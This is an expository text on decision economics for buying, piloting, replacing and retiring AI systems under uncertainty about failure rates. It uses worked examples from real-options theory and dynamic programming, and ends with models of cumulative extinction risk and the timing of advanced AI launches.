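In the example, the buyer's uncertainty ends after two years, but economists have also studied investments whose value keeps changing. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel modeled a project whose benefits and cost both vary randomly over time. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this approach standard in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

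In its simplest form, the project costs a fixed amount C and its benefits have a present value V, which moves up and down by random percentages. The firm should invest only when:

V > C · β / (β − 1)

The number β enters the calculation when the firm chooses a trigger, the value V* at which it will invest. The firm gains V* − C when it reaches the trigger, but that gain is in the future and may never arrive. For a value that moves in this way, a dollar received when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β dollars today. If β is 2 and the trigger is twice today's value, for example, that dollar is worth 25 cents today. The firm chooses V* to maximize (V* − C) · (V/V*)^β. Setting the derivative to zero gives V* = C · β / (β − 1).

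The value of β is the positive solution of this equation:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here σ is the volatility of V (roughly the size of a typical yearly change), r is the discount rate, and δ is the benefit the firm loses by waiting a year, as a share of V. Suppose r and δ are both 4 per cent and σ is 20 per cent. The middle term is then zero, leaving 0.02 · β(β − 1) = 0.04. So β(β − 1) = 2, which gives β = 2 and β / (β − 1) = 2.

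A project that costs $30 million should then be delayed until it is worth $60 million. If it is worth $40 million today, investing now gains $10 million. Waiting until it is worth $60 million gains $30 million, and the value of that gain today is $30 million × (40/60)², or $13.3 million.

The factor depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps r at 4 per cent.

| Volatility σ | Factor if δ = 4% | Factor if δ = 8% |
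|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to expand capacity, and found that it explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. Mining companies can measure the volatility of copper's market price, but the failure rate of an AI system has no market price, so its volatility can't be measured in the same way.

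In the running example, investing means buying B, and V is the $37.6 million of losses that B prevents. A buyer who waits with A in service expects to lose $2.5 million a year, so δ is about 6.6 per cent. With r at 3 per cent and an assumed volatility of 20 per cent, the factor is 1.44, so the buyer should not buy B until V reaches about $43 million. This agrees with the earlier result that the buyer should start with A.

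The agreement is only rough support, because the example does not fit the rule's assumptions. The rule assumes V drifts up and down forever. The buyer's estimate will instead jump once, to a low or high figure, and the losses left to prevent will shrink as the 20 years run out. An AI buyer who can list the possible failure rates should use the direct calculation. The rule is more useful as a warning that a project barely worth its cost is often not worth an irreversible commitment yet.

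### Deploying, piloting or waiting when AI keeps improving

Besides waiting to learn about an existing design, the buyer might wait because next year's AI will be better. Tewari models this choice over two periods.

AI has quality m today and an unknown quality M in the next period, with mean μ. A firm with skill k at using AI earns k times the quality in each period in which it uses the system. Full deployment has a sunk cost of I. The payoff from deploying today is:

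k · m − I + g · (k + d) · (m + ρ(μ − m))

The first two terms are today's surplus and the cost. The rest is next period's surplus, multiplied by a discount factor g. By then the firm has gained skill d from running the system, and the system has incorporated a share ρ of the improvement in AI.

A firm that waits pays nothing today. In the next period it sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that is profitable, so its payoff is g times the average of kM − I, with negative outcomes counted as zero. A firm that runs a pilot pays p today and raises its skill by ℓ. It then faces the same choice as the firm that waited, but deploys if (k + ℓ)M is greater than I.

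Tewari sets m = 1, k = 0.8, I = 2, g = 0.95, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12. The table combines values from the paper with others calculated from the same formulas. The last column gives the lowest ρ at which deploying at once is the best choice.

| Mean quality next period, μ | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, ρ = 0.2 | Deploy, ρ = 0.8 | Lowest ρ for deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | 0.054 | 0.66 |
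| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.73 |

Faster progress raises the value of all three choices, but it can raise the value of deploying today the least. For a system that captures 60 per cent of later improvement, deploying is worth 0.206 and is the best choice if the firm expects a quality of 1.8. If the firm expects 2.4, deploying is worth 0.548 but a pilot is worth 0.726, so the firm should hold off on deploying. Tewari calls this effect, in which faster progress becomes a reason to hold off, the AI waiting paradox.

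The paradox arises because a firm that deploys today gets only the share ρ of any extra improvement, while a firm that delays gets all of it, but only if it eventually deploys. With these numbers, a small rise in expected quality raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying now if ρ is below 0.8 times the probability that later deployment will be profitable. For a pilot, the multiplier is 1.2 because the firm will be more skilled when it deploys.

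Greater uncertainty about future AI also makes waiting and piloting more valuable. If the range of possible outcomes widens but the mean stays the same, a firm that waits or runs a pilot can skip the bad outcomes and use the good ones. The value of deploying today does not change, because it depends only on the mean.

A fixed design, with ρ at 0, is worth −0.25 in this model however fast AI improves. Its value is negative partly because the horizon is short. A third period of service would add about 0.90 and raise its value to 0.65, although the other choices would gain too. A buyer who expects 20 years of steady work from a system has much more time to recover its cost than the firm in the model.

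The model is not fitted to data, and the paper's checks confirm the formulas without testing whether they match real firms. Testing the theory would require records of individual projects over time, showing how each was built, when it moved from pilot to full use, and what it earned. Tewari, who works at the venture investment firm Omega Venture Partners, says the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold.

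A pilot in this model also has a different purpose from the one worth $5.2 million. It always raises the firm's skill by a known amount but provides no information about the failure rate. A real pilot can both build skill and provide evidence about the failure rate. Tewari would judge a pilot by how much of what the firm learns will still be useful after the model changes. A hospital might keep a set of test cases, rules for access to patient data, and knowledge of which errors staff tend to miss. A polished demonstration of one vendor's current model may teach the firm very little that it can use with the next one.

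### Paying for a modular design

A modular design keeps the model separate from the data, software and checks around it, so the organisation can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The organisation invests in this separation at the start to gain option value, which is the value of being able to change the design later.

In the running example, suppose replacing A in year 2 would cost $45 million if the buyer had connected it tightly to other software, but $30 million if the design were modular. The buyer will need to replace A only if the failure rate is high, which has a probability of 0.5. The $15 million saving would come in two years, so it is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.94. Modularity is therefore worth 0.5 × $15 million × 0.94, or about $7.1 million. If the buyer thought the chance of the high rate was only 10 per cent, modularity would be worth $1.4 million.

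With a modular design, the organisation has to pay engineers to build and maintain the extra interfaces even if it never replaces anything. The system may also respond more slowly, and the connecting software can fail. If that software adds one failure every 200 years, each costing $50 million, the expected loss rises by about $2.1 million, which offsets nearly a third of the $7.1 million.

In a second, continuous-time version of Tewari's model, full modularity raises a system's income by 60 per cent and lowers its sunk cost by 35 per cent. A firm would then deploy when AI is 41 per cent as good as it would need to be for a system with no modularity. Tewari acknowledges that modularity has costs but leaves them out of the formulas, so this result cannot be used to decide how much modularity to pay for.

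Sometimes a design is better because it is inflexible. Taalas's chips, for example, get much of their speed and low running cost from having the model's weights built in. The buyer of such a system has to weigh the savings from a fixed design against the option value lost.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

Expecting to know more later is not always a reason for an organisation to be more cautious now. In the running example, the buyer chooses the riskier design when it expects to learn A's failure rate, because the cautious design costs $30 million that it may not need to spend.

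Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for simple cases, such as developing all of a piece of land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when the choice is a matter of degree. Many AI decisions are of this kind, such as how many of a hospital group's departments will use A.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general test for whether the prospect of better information later should lead a decision-maker to do more or less today. The test starts with the effect of a little more activity today on expected future welfare, and plots that effect against what the decision-maker might later believe. Better information spreads out those possible beliefs. If the curve is concave, the spread lowers the average effect, by Jensen's inequality, and the decision-maker should do less today.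 If the curve is convex, the decision-maker should do more. If it is neither, the test is inconclusive.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, applied the test to climate change and showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. When they added learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model, they found that under most assumptions current emissions cuts should be smaller if better information is coming. Many economists had argued that the prospect of learning more about the damage was a reason to cut emissions further now.

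*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) explains why expecting to learn more later can justify either more or less caution now. It considers a product that may prove toxic, where the eventual damage depends on how much people have used over time. If scientists will soon measure the toxicity, society can adjust its later use to the result, which makes prevention today less urgent. But because later use will depend on the result, society faces more risk before the result is known, which is a reason to use less today.

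In their model, the prospect of information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion. For a utility function v, risk aversion (−v″/v′) measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence (−v‴/v″) measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier.

This condition is hard to meet in a common family of utility functions, those with constant relative risk aversion γ. At consumption x, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is less than 1. Someone with γ = 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a γ above 1, and in this model the prospect of learning should lead them to use more of the product today. They may still use little of it overall, because the result only concerns how their choice changes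 when they expect to learn.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than these papers suggest. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may still occur when the condition fails. They also define flexibility differently. Epstein had studied a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. He found that the prospect of learning could lead the firm to buy either fewer or more machines, and took this as evidence against the effect.

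Narain and colleagues reply that the flexible choice also changes. If workers can easily do the machines' job, a firm with few machines can still produce a wide range of output, but otherwise it needs more machines to do so. In both cases, the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible choice. This preserves the effect partly by redefining it, but the new definition is reasonable because a firm cares about what it can produce, not how many machines it owns.

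They accept that the effect does not hold for people who want steady consumption and will not trade much of it between years. They consider this a special case, because investments are usually valued by adding up their discounted benefits. The running example uses this method, so their argument supports keeping the flexible choice open, but it does not establish which choice is flexible. If the system is repairable and cheap to replace, the flexible choice is the cheaper design. If errors build up, for example in patient records that other systems copy, using A in fewer departments at first may keep more options open.

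### Whether the organisation will act on bad news

The calculation that favours A assumes that the buyer will replace A if its failure rate proves high. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal questioned this kind of assumption in a 2004 article, *What is not a real option*. An option has value only if the firm will make a real decision later and can limit its losses by stopping. But people working on a failing project can often propose a repair or a new purpose for it, so no result counts as final proof that it has failed.

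In the running example, if the failure rate is high and the buyer replaces A with probability q, the expected cost of starting with A is 37.6 − 15.3q, in millions of dollars. At q = 1 this is $22.3 million, as before. At q = 0.5 it is about $30 million, the same as B. So the buyer should choose B at the start if there is less than an even chance that managers would really replace A.

Managers may have good excuses for keeping A, such as that the first few failures were normal startup problems or that the replacement budget has gone elsewhere. The person who would have to request $30 million may also be the one who recommended A two years earlier.

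A buyer can make replacement more likely by setting a rule before it installs the system. With 100 copies of A, it could decide to replace A if the copies fail eight or more times in total in the first two years. If failures are independent, the buyer would replace A unnecessarily in about one in 1,000 cases when the failure rate is low, and would wrongly keep it in about three in 1,000 cases when the rate is high. The buyer should also reserve the money for a replacement and name someone other than A's sponsor to make the decision.

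Pilots need a similar rule. Tewari recommends stating in advance which result will lead to full deployment and which will end the project. Without such a rule, a pilot can run for years as a regular expense, and the organisation gets neither the benefits of the system nor a clear reason to give it up.

### What waiting costs

A buyer who waits avoids A's failures but also goes without a new system. Suppose other organisations already use A, and the buyer can learn its failure rate from their records in two years. The buyer could keep its old system until then and install whichever design proves cheaper.

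Waiting two years instead of starting on A now avoids $4.9 million in expected losses from failures, but the buyer also loses whatever A would have contributed in that time. Waiting is therefore better only if that contribution is less than about $2.5 million a year, A's expected yearly loss from failures. A hospital group that expects A to save $10 million a year in staff time should start now and be ready to replace it.

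Waiting also works only if someone else produces the information. If every buyer waits for the others, nobody will learn how often A fails. An organisation with unusual data may learn little even when others use A first, because their failure rate may differ from its own.

Competition makes waiting less attractive if early users win customers or hire the few engineers who know the system. Tewari accounts for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of waiting or piloting, which lowers the ρ at which deploying at once becomes the best choice. Tewari does not model how competitors would respond to each other.

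A buyer may also wait in the hope that B will become cheaper. If B's price were certain to fall to $24 million in two years, a buyer who waited would benefit, but so would one who started with A and later needed to switch. The lower future price is therefore a reason to delay buying B, but not to go without a system in the meantime.

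## Deciding when to replace a system in service

After design A enters service, its owner should repeat the comparison with B every year and after any failure or supplier notice.

### The review rule

A review has four steps:

1. Update the distribution for the failure rate with the record since the last review.
2. Multiply its mean by the loss per failure and by the discount factor for the remaining years, (1 − e^(−r(T − t))) / r, where t is the number of years A has already served.
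3. Estimate what replacement would cost today.
4. Replace the system if the expected loss from keeping it is greater than that cost.

Suppose an organisation runs a single installation of A and initially thought failure rates of 1 and 9 per cent were equally likely. After five years without a failure, the chance of the high rate has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, and the mean rate from 5 to 4.2 per cent. The discount factor for the remaining 15 years is 12.08, so keeping A has an expected cost of $25.4 million. This is less than the $30 million cost of replacing it, so the organisation should keep A.

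If A instead fails during its first year, the chance of the high rate rises to 89 per cent and the mean rate to 8.1 per cent. Keeping A for the remaining 19 years would then cost about $59 million, and the organisation should replace it. One failure changes the estimate much more than five years without a failure, because a failure is nine times as likely at the high rate as at the low one, while five years without a failure are only one and a half times as likely at the low rate as at the high one.

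The break-even rate rises as the service life runs out, because a replacement has less time to recover its cost. It rises faster if the replacement cost also grows, as in the earlier example, where the cost grew from $30 million on the first day to $38 million in year 5 and $45 million in year 10.

| Review at end of year | Break-even rate if C stays at $30m | Break-even rate if C grows | Mean rate after no failures | Mean rate after one failure |
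|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 10.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |

If the cost grows, even the high rate of 9 per cent is below break-even by year 10, which is the trap described earlier.

### Money already spent

Sunk costs are as irrelevant to a review as they are to the first choice. Suppose that A has failed once in five years, which puts the expected cost of keeping it at $47.5 million, and that replacing it costs $38 million. A manager who adds the $12 million already spent on connecting A to other software will put the cost of replacement at $50 million and wrongly keep A. An accountant may still have to write off A's remaining book value, but the write-off records money spent years ago.

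Earlier work does count if it makes the replacement cheaper. If B can reuse half the existing connections, the organisation should subtract the saving from C.

The opposite mistake is to replace A because its failure has already cost $50 million, since that loss is sunk too. The failure matters to the review only as evidence about future failures, so an owner who already knew that A's failure rate was 1 per cent should keep A after a failure.

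### The price of learning from failures

An organisation might plan to start with A and replace it with B the first time it fails. If it always makes the replacement, and the replacement cost stays at $30 million, the plan's expected cost is $32.8 million, more than buying B at the start. (Skipping the replacement when few years remain lowers this to the $31.5 million in the previous section.) About $20.5 million of the $32.8 million is the loss from that first failure, which gives the owner only a piece of information before it also pays for B.

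*An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* (Fox, 1965) considers a related maintenance problem, in which an owner does not know how quickly a type of part wears out. The owner learns more from a failure in service than from a planned replacement, which shows only that the part would have lasted longer than the interval. Longer intervals therefore let the owner learn more but cause more failures. This knowledge stays useful because the owner will keep installing the same type of part. An organisation that permanently stops using A has no later copy of A to apply it to, so it has even less reason to learn by letting A fail.

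Near misses, meaning dangerous errors that someone catches in time, provide similar evidence at much lower cost. Suppose staff catch nine such errors for every one that gets through. At the high failure rate, the organisation then sees nearly one near miss or failure a year, instead of one failure every eleven years. If it logs all of these events and replaces A at the end of year 2 when there has been at least one, the probability of replacement is 83 per cent if the failure rate is high and 18 per cent if it is low. Under this rule, starting with A has an expected cost of $26.8 million, $3.2 million less than buying B.

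Continued testing can serve the same purpose. Nine extra copies of A that process different real cases, with nobody acting on their output, would produce events at the same rate. Unless the organisation can check that output for less than $3.2 million over the two years, it would do better to buy B.

Near misses are only useful if their ratio to real failures stays roughly stable. If staff grow used to A and check it less carefully, the log gets shorter while the failure rate goes up. The organisation can test for this by planting known errors and counting how many of them staff catch. Staff will also report fewer near misses if managers blame the people who report them.

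### Replacement as a series of decisions

The review rule compares replacing A now with keeping it to the end of its service life. But an owner who keeps A this year can still replace it next year, so the rule overstates the cost of keeping A. Dynamic programming avoids this by evaluating each decision on the assumption that the owner will also make the later ones well.

The best-known application to replacement is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher gave Rust about ten years of records on 162 buses, including monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after more than 200,000 miles and about five years. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest buses.

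Each month, Zurcher could keep an engine and pay its running costs, or replace it with a rebuilt one. Let x be the engine's mileage, c(x) its expected costs for the month, m the miles it will cover before the next decision, and R the cost of replacement. The discount factor g is what a dollar next month is worth today. The lowest expected cost from now on, J(x), satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(x) = the smaller of c(x) + g · E[J(x + m)] and R + c(0) + g · E[J(m)]

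The first expression is the cost of keeping the engine. It adds this month's costs to the average cost of continuing from a higher mileage and making the best decision every month after that. The second is the cost of replacing the engine, which resets the mileage to zero. J appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts from a guess for J and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

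Zurcher replaced some engines at little more than 80,000 miles and others at more than 380,000. This does not fit the simplest version of the model, in which he should replace every engine once it reaches the same fixed mileage. Rust therefore allowed for information that Zurcher had but that was not in the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running well or a shortage of free space in the workshop. The model then gives a probability of replacement at each mileage. Rust's program tried different cost figures, solved the Bellman equation for each, and kept the figures that made Zurcher's decisions most likely.

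Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 buses, although the newer engines cost about 25 per cent more to replace. According to the estimates, he did so because he believed that the monthly costs of a newer bus rose faster, by about $3.75 for every 5,000 miles compared with $1.70 for a 1975 bus.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher considered only the current month, replacing an engine when that month's costs exceeded the price of a new one. The model in which he looked ahead fitted better, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones, so the statistical evidence is only moderate. But for the current-month model to explain the same decisions, a newer bus's monthly costs would also have to rise by an implausible amount, about $126 for every 5,000 miles. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, later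 resolved discrepancies in how Rust and others had processed the data, and replicated Rust's estimates and tests.

Rust inferred what Zurcher believed about costs by assuming that he decided well. Rust did not check those beliefs, because he had no records of unexpected breakdowns and could not separate their cost from that of ordinary maintenance. An organisation with one AI system will make the decision only once or twice, so it cannot learn from a hundred earlier replacements, but it can record failures and costs directly and put them into the equation.

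For design A, the owner's belief b about the failure rate takes the place of mileage, and the year t matters because the service life ends:

J(t, b) = the smaller of C and λ(b) · L + e^(−r) · E[J(t + 1, b′)]

Here λ(b) is the mean rate under the current belief, and b′ is next year's belief, which depends on whether A fails in the meantime. J is zero at the end of year 20, so the owner starts there and works backwards. A spreadsheet can do this when there are two possible rates.

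The option to replace later can reverse the decision. After two years without a failure, keeping A for the remaining 18 years has an expected cost of $32.6 million, so an owner who could replace it only at that review should do so for $30 million. If the owner can keep A for now and replace it after a later failure, the expected cost falls to about $28.5 million, and the owner should wait. Under the simple rule, the owner should replace a failure-free A at any review in the first three years, but under the dynamic programme, only in the first year. At year 5 the owner should keep A under either method, and the option to replace it later lowers the expected cost from $25.4 million to $23.7 million.

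An owner who does not want to build the spreadsheet can rely on the simple rule when it favors keeping A, because the option to replace A later only makes keeping it cheaper. If the rule favors replacing A by a small margin, the owner should do the longer calculation, provided that C is not about to rise.

### Why age alone is no reason to replace

Planned replacement of a part is worthwhile only if the part's failure rate rises with age and a failure in service costs more than a planned replacement. Kamins and McCall stated these conditions in *Rules for Planned Replacement of Aircraft and Missile Parts* (1962). Bus engines wear out, so their mileage matters in deciding when to replace them. If a part does not wear out, replacing it with an identical one before it fails gains nothing. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan gave the standard treatment of planned replacement in their 1965 book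 *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*.

Nakagawa and Zhao (2013), in *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times*, give the cost formula. Suppose an owner replaces a part at age s or when it fails, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs P and a replacement after a failure costs F, which is larger. The average cost per year is:

(P + (F − P) · probability of failure before age s) / average time until replacement

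At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure before age s is 1 − e^(−λs), and the average time until replacement is (1 − e^(−λs)) / λ. The formula then becomes:

λP / (1 − e^(−λs)) + λ(F − P)

Only the first term depends on s, and it falls as s increases, so the owner should never replace the part before it fails. For example, a pump might fail at a rate of 0.2 a year and cost $1,000 to replace on schedule or $5,000 to replace after a failure. Replacing it every two years costs about $1,410 a year on average, replacing it every five years costs about $1,120, and replacing it only after failures costs $1,000. An old pump is as likely to survive the next year as a new one, so each early replacement wastes $1,000.

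The answer changes if the part wears out. Suppose a part survives one random shock and fails at the second, so an older part is more likely to be one shock from failure. If a planned replacement costs a tenth as much as a failure, the best replacement age is about a third of the part's average life, according to Nakagawa and Zhao's figures. Their formulas imply that replacing the part at that age costs 27 per cent less than waiting for it to fail.

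The weights of an AI model do not wear out, so reinstalling the same model because it is ten years old achieves nothing. If the server wears out, the owner can replace it separately. Replacing A with B before A fails may still be worthwhile, because B is a different design with a lower failure rate.

Even for parts that do wear out, uncertainty can remove the case for planned replacement. In *Adaptive Age Replacement*, Fox (1966) studied an owner who knows that a part's failure rate rises with age but not how steeply. As the part survives, the owner's estimate of its current failure rate rises at first, then falls because a part that has lasted so long is probably durable. For some beliefs about how steeply the rate rises, a simplified version of Fox's policy never schedules a replacement, although an owner who knew the true rate would always schedule one. The air conditioners in Proschan's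 study looked more reliable with age for a similar reason.

### When performance gets worse

The failure rate of a fixed design can still rise if its conditions of use change, as when a hospital starts to see different patients. This looks like wear in the failure record, but a new copy of A would face the same patients and fail just as often. Only a different design or a narrower use of A can help.

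An organisation that averages failures over the whole record will be late to notice a rising failure rate. Suppose it runs 100 copies of A, loses $0.5 million each time one fails, and sees 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 failures in the first five years. The average rate is 4 per cent per copy per year, below the year-5 break-even rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate in year 5 was 8 per cent.

The owner should first ask whether chance could explain the increase. The system failed 4 times in the first two years and 13 times in the last two. If the rate had been constant and the failures independent, each of these 17 would have been equally likely to fall in either pair of years. The chance of 13 or more in the later pair would then be about 2.5 per cent, so the failure rate has probably risen.

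The owner can allow for the trend by giving each year half the weight of the year after it, both in the count of failures and in the years of exposure. The weighted rate is 6 per cent. At that rate, keeping A for 15 more years costs $36.2 million, slightly less than the $38 million that replacement costs by then. But if the rate keeps growing by 5 per cent of its value each year, keeping A costs $52.5 million and the owner should replace it. The decision depends on whether the trend will continue, and the owner cannot tell that from the failure count.

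Reading the 13 recent failures may help more than further statistics. If most of them involve one new kind of case, staff could handle those cases and leave the rest to A. The owner should then compare the costs, over the remaining years, of keeping A as it is, keeping A while staff handle the new cases, and replacing A.

### When better designs keep arriving

Even when a replacement is worth its cost, postponing it may be better. If C stays at $30 million, postponing for a year saves $0.9 million in interest at 3 per cent but adds another year of A's failures, which cost λ · L. Ignoring what the owner might learn in the meantime, postponing is therefore worthwhile only if A's mean failure rate is below r · C / L, or 1.8 per cent.

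Waiting is more attractive when the cost of replacement is falling. If the full cost of moving to B falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting a year saves about $3.9 million. An owner who estimates A's failure rate at 5 per cent expects to lose $2.5 million to failures in that year and should wait. If A fails in the first year, the owner's mean estimate of the rate rises to 8.1 per cent and the expected loss to $4.1 million, so the owner should replace A at once.

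New designs usually arrive at irregular intervals, and the owner doesn't know when the next one will come. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, modelled a firm that expects a series of improvements and revises its expectations as time passes since the last one. The firm should adopt the best technology available once its own has fallen behind by more than a threshold. Balcer and Lippman also found that a firm can be right to reject a technology and later right to buy the same one if no further advance has appeared.

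Suppose the owner knows that A's failure rate is 9 per cent and can buy B today for $30 million. A rumoured design, which may appear within a year, would do the same job for $20 million. Waiting a year for it costs $4.4 million in expected failures, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the new design appearing is above about 37 per cent. An owner who initially puts that chance at 50 per cent should wait. If the year passes without the new design appearing and the owner lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, it should buy B.

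*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for the claim that expected improvements strongly influence people who are considering an innovation. In a field that improves every few months, there is always a better design to wait for, so an owner can end up waiting indefinitely. An owner can avoid this by estimating how likely the next design is to arrive and when, then weighing the wait against the failures A would have in the meantime.

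### When the supplier sets the date

If A depends on a supplier's model or service, the supplier may discontinue it before year 20. OpenAI, for instance, gave Agent Builder customers 180 days' notice of the product's shutdown on 30 November 2026.

If the buyer knows before purchase when A will be retired, that date replaces T in the calculation of A's failure losses, and the buyer also has to add the cost of a replacement. Suppose A's supplier will retire it after eight years. At a mean rate of 5 per cent, A's expected loss is then $17.8 million. Buying B in year 8 to cover the other 12 years adds $23.6 million in present value, which brings the total for A to $41.4 million, compared with $30 million for B.

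Usually the buyer knows only that the supplier could retire A at some point. If the chance of retirement is a constant h per year, the discount factor for A's failure losses becomes:

(1 − e^(−(r + h)T)) / (r + h)

With h at 10 per cent, the factor falls from 15.04 to 7.12, about what it would be if the system were certain to be retired after eight years. The expected cost of forced replacement is C · h times this factor, or $21.4 million, which brings the total for A to $39.2 million. A buyer who owns the model and its hardware avoids the cost of forced replacement.

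A retirement notice can be a reason to replace a system early. An owner whose copy of A has run for five years without a failure should keep it if 15 years remain. If the supplier then announces that it will retire A in three years, the owner will have to buy B anyway and must decide only when. Waiting until A is retired has an expected cost of $33.5 million, with $6.0 million lost to failures and $27.4 million in present value paid for B. Buying B now costs $30 million, so the owner should do that. Waiting would be cheaper only if A's mean failure rate were below 1.8 per cent, and it is 4.2 per cent. If the owner would need no system after those three years, it should keep A.

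The length of notice the supplier gives before retiring A also matters. If moving to B takes a year and the supplier gives six months' notice, the organisation will either spend six months without a system or cut its tests short. If A saves it $10 million a year, a six-month gap costs $5 million. At a 10 per cent yearly chance of retirement, the expected cost over the service life is about $3.6 million, and the organisation could pay up to that amount at the start for a contract that guarantees a year's notice.

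## When a failure leaves nothing to replace

If a design's failures are terminal, replacing it helps only before the first failure. If design A's failures are terminal, its risk of failing within 20 years is 51 per cent. A buyer that learned the failure rate after two years, and replaced A if the rate was high, would cut this risk to 17 per cent. But it would have to learn the rate from near misses or from other organisations' copies of A, because its own first failure would be terminal.

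Being able to replace a system later doesn't reduce a risk that comes at launch. Suppose a trading system has a 5 per cent chance, on its first day of use, of bankrupting a firm worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, and the right to replace the system next year doesn't change that. Testing that removes a fifth of the risk before launch is worth up to $10 million.

Most writing on this problem concerns AI that might kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Writers usually measure the loss in terms of the chance of survival, years of life or welfare instead of money, but the mathematics is much the same as for the firm.

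### How small risks add up

Even a terminal failure rate of 0.1 per cent a year gives a risk of about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years, by the formula 1 − e^(−λT). At any constant rate above zero, failure becomes nearly certain if the period is long enough.

If the rate instead starts at 0.1 per cent and halves at the end of each century, the expected number of failures is 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third. These numbers never add up to more than 0.2, so the total risk stays near 18 per cent however long the period. (If the rate falls smoothly, halving every 100 years, the total is 13 per cent.)

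A slower fall in the failure rate may not be enough to limit the total risk. If the annual rate is 0.1 per cent in the first century, half that in the second, a third of the first century's rate in the third and so on, the risk of failure reaches 25 per cent after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty. A fixed design cannot improve itself, so its owner should assume a constant rate unless the conditions around it become safer.

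Risk also adds up over repeated launches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continuing AI development, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases would mean limiting each release to a risk of about 0.06 per cent.

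### How long to wait before a launch

A developer can often make a launch safer by waiting, but other dangers continue in the meantime. The simplest model of this choice uses two rates. Each year there is a risk δ that something else, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys civilisation. The chance that the new system does so, if its developer launches it in year t, is p. Safety research reduces p at a rate γ, so p = p₀ · e^(−γt). The model assumes that a successful launch ends all the other dangers. The chance of a good outcome is then:

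e^(−δt) · (1 − p)

A little more waiting reduces the first factor at the rate δ and raises the second at the rate γp / (1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, which gives:

p = δ / (γ + δ)

The developer should wait until the risk falls below this level, then launch. If γ is 10 per cent and δ is 0.1 per cent, the level is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is 30 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 96 per cent, and most of the remaining 4 per cent comes from the other dangers.

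Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits this minimal model to Binder (2021). Its answer depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- *Research can remove the whole risk.* If it can never get p below 5 per cent, the best launch level rises from 1 to 5.9 per cent.
- *Research keeps making progress.* If γ is zero, the rule recommends launching at any risk short of certain disaster, because waiting gains nothing and the other dangers would eventually destroy civilisation anyway.
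- *The other dangers never shrink.* If δ halves each century, as in the earlier example, civilisation has an 82 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without the system. If survival is all that matters, launching at a risk above 18 per cent is then worse than never launching.
- *Time before the launch has no value.* The model gives no credit for centuries of ordinary life without the system, and no weight to the people who die while they wait for it.

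The answer also depends on who decides. A government that believes it faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of its own destruction, for example from a hostile neighbour, would replace δ with that figure. It would then launch at a risk of 9 per cent, after about eight years instead of 30.

### Weighing economic growth against extinction

The minimal model treats every good outcome as equally good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to become richer. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends that paper, starting with the simplest version. Society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by a fixed percentage each year and carries a fixed yearly risk of extinction. Society decides in advance how many years to run the AI, then takes all the risk and receives all the growth at once.

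The answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility functions described earlier. Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times average yearly consumption, and this fixes the scale. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with further consumption. Society should run the AI until:

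value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

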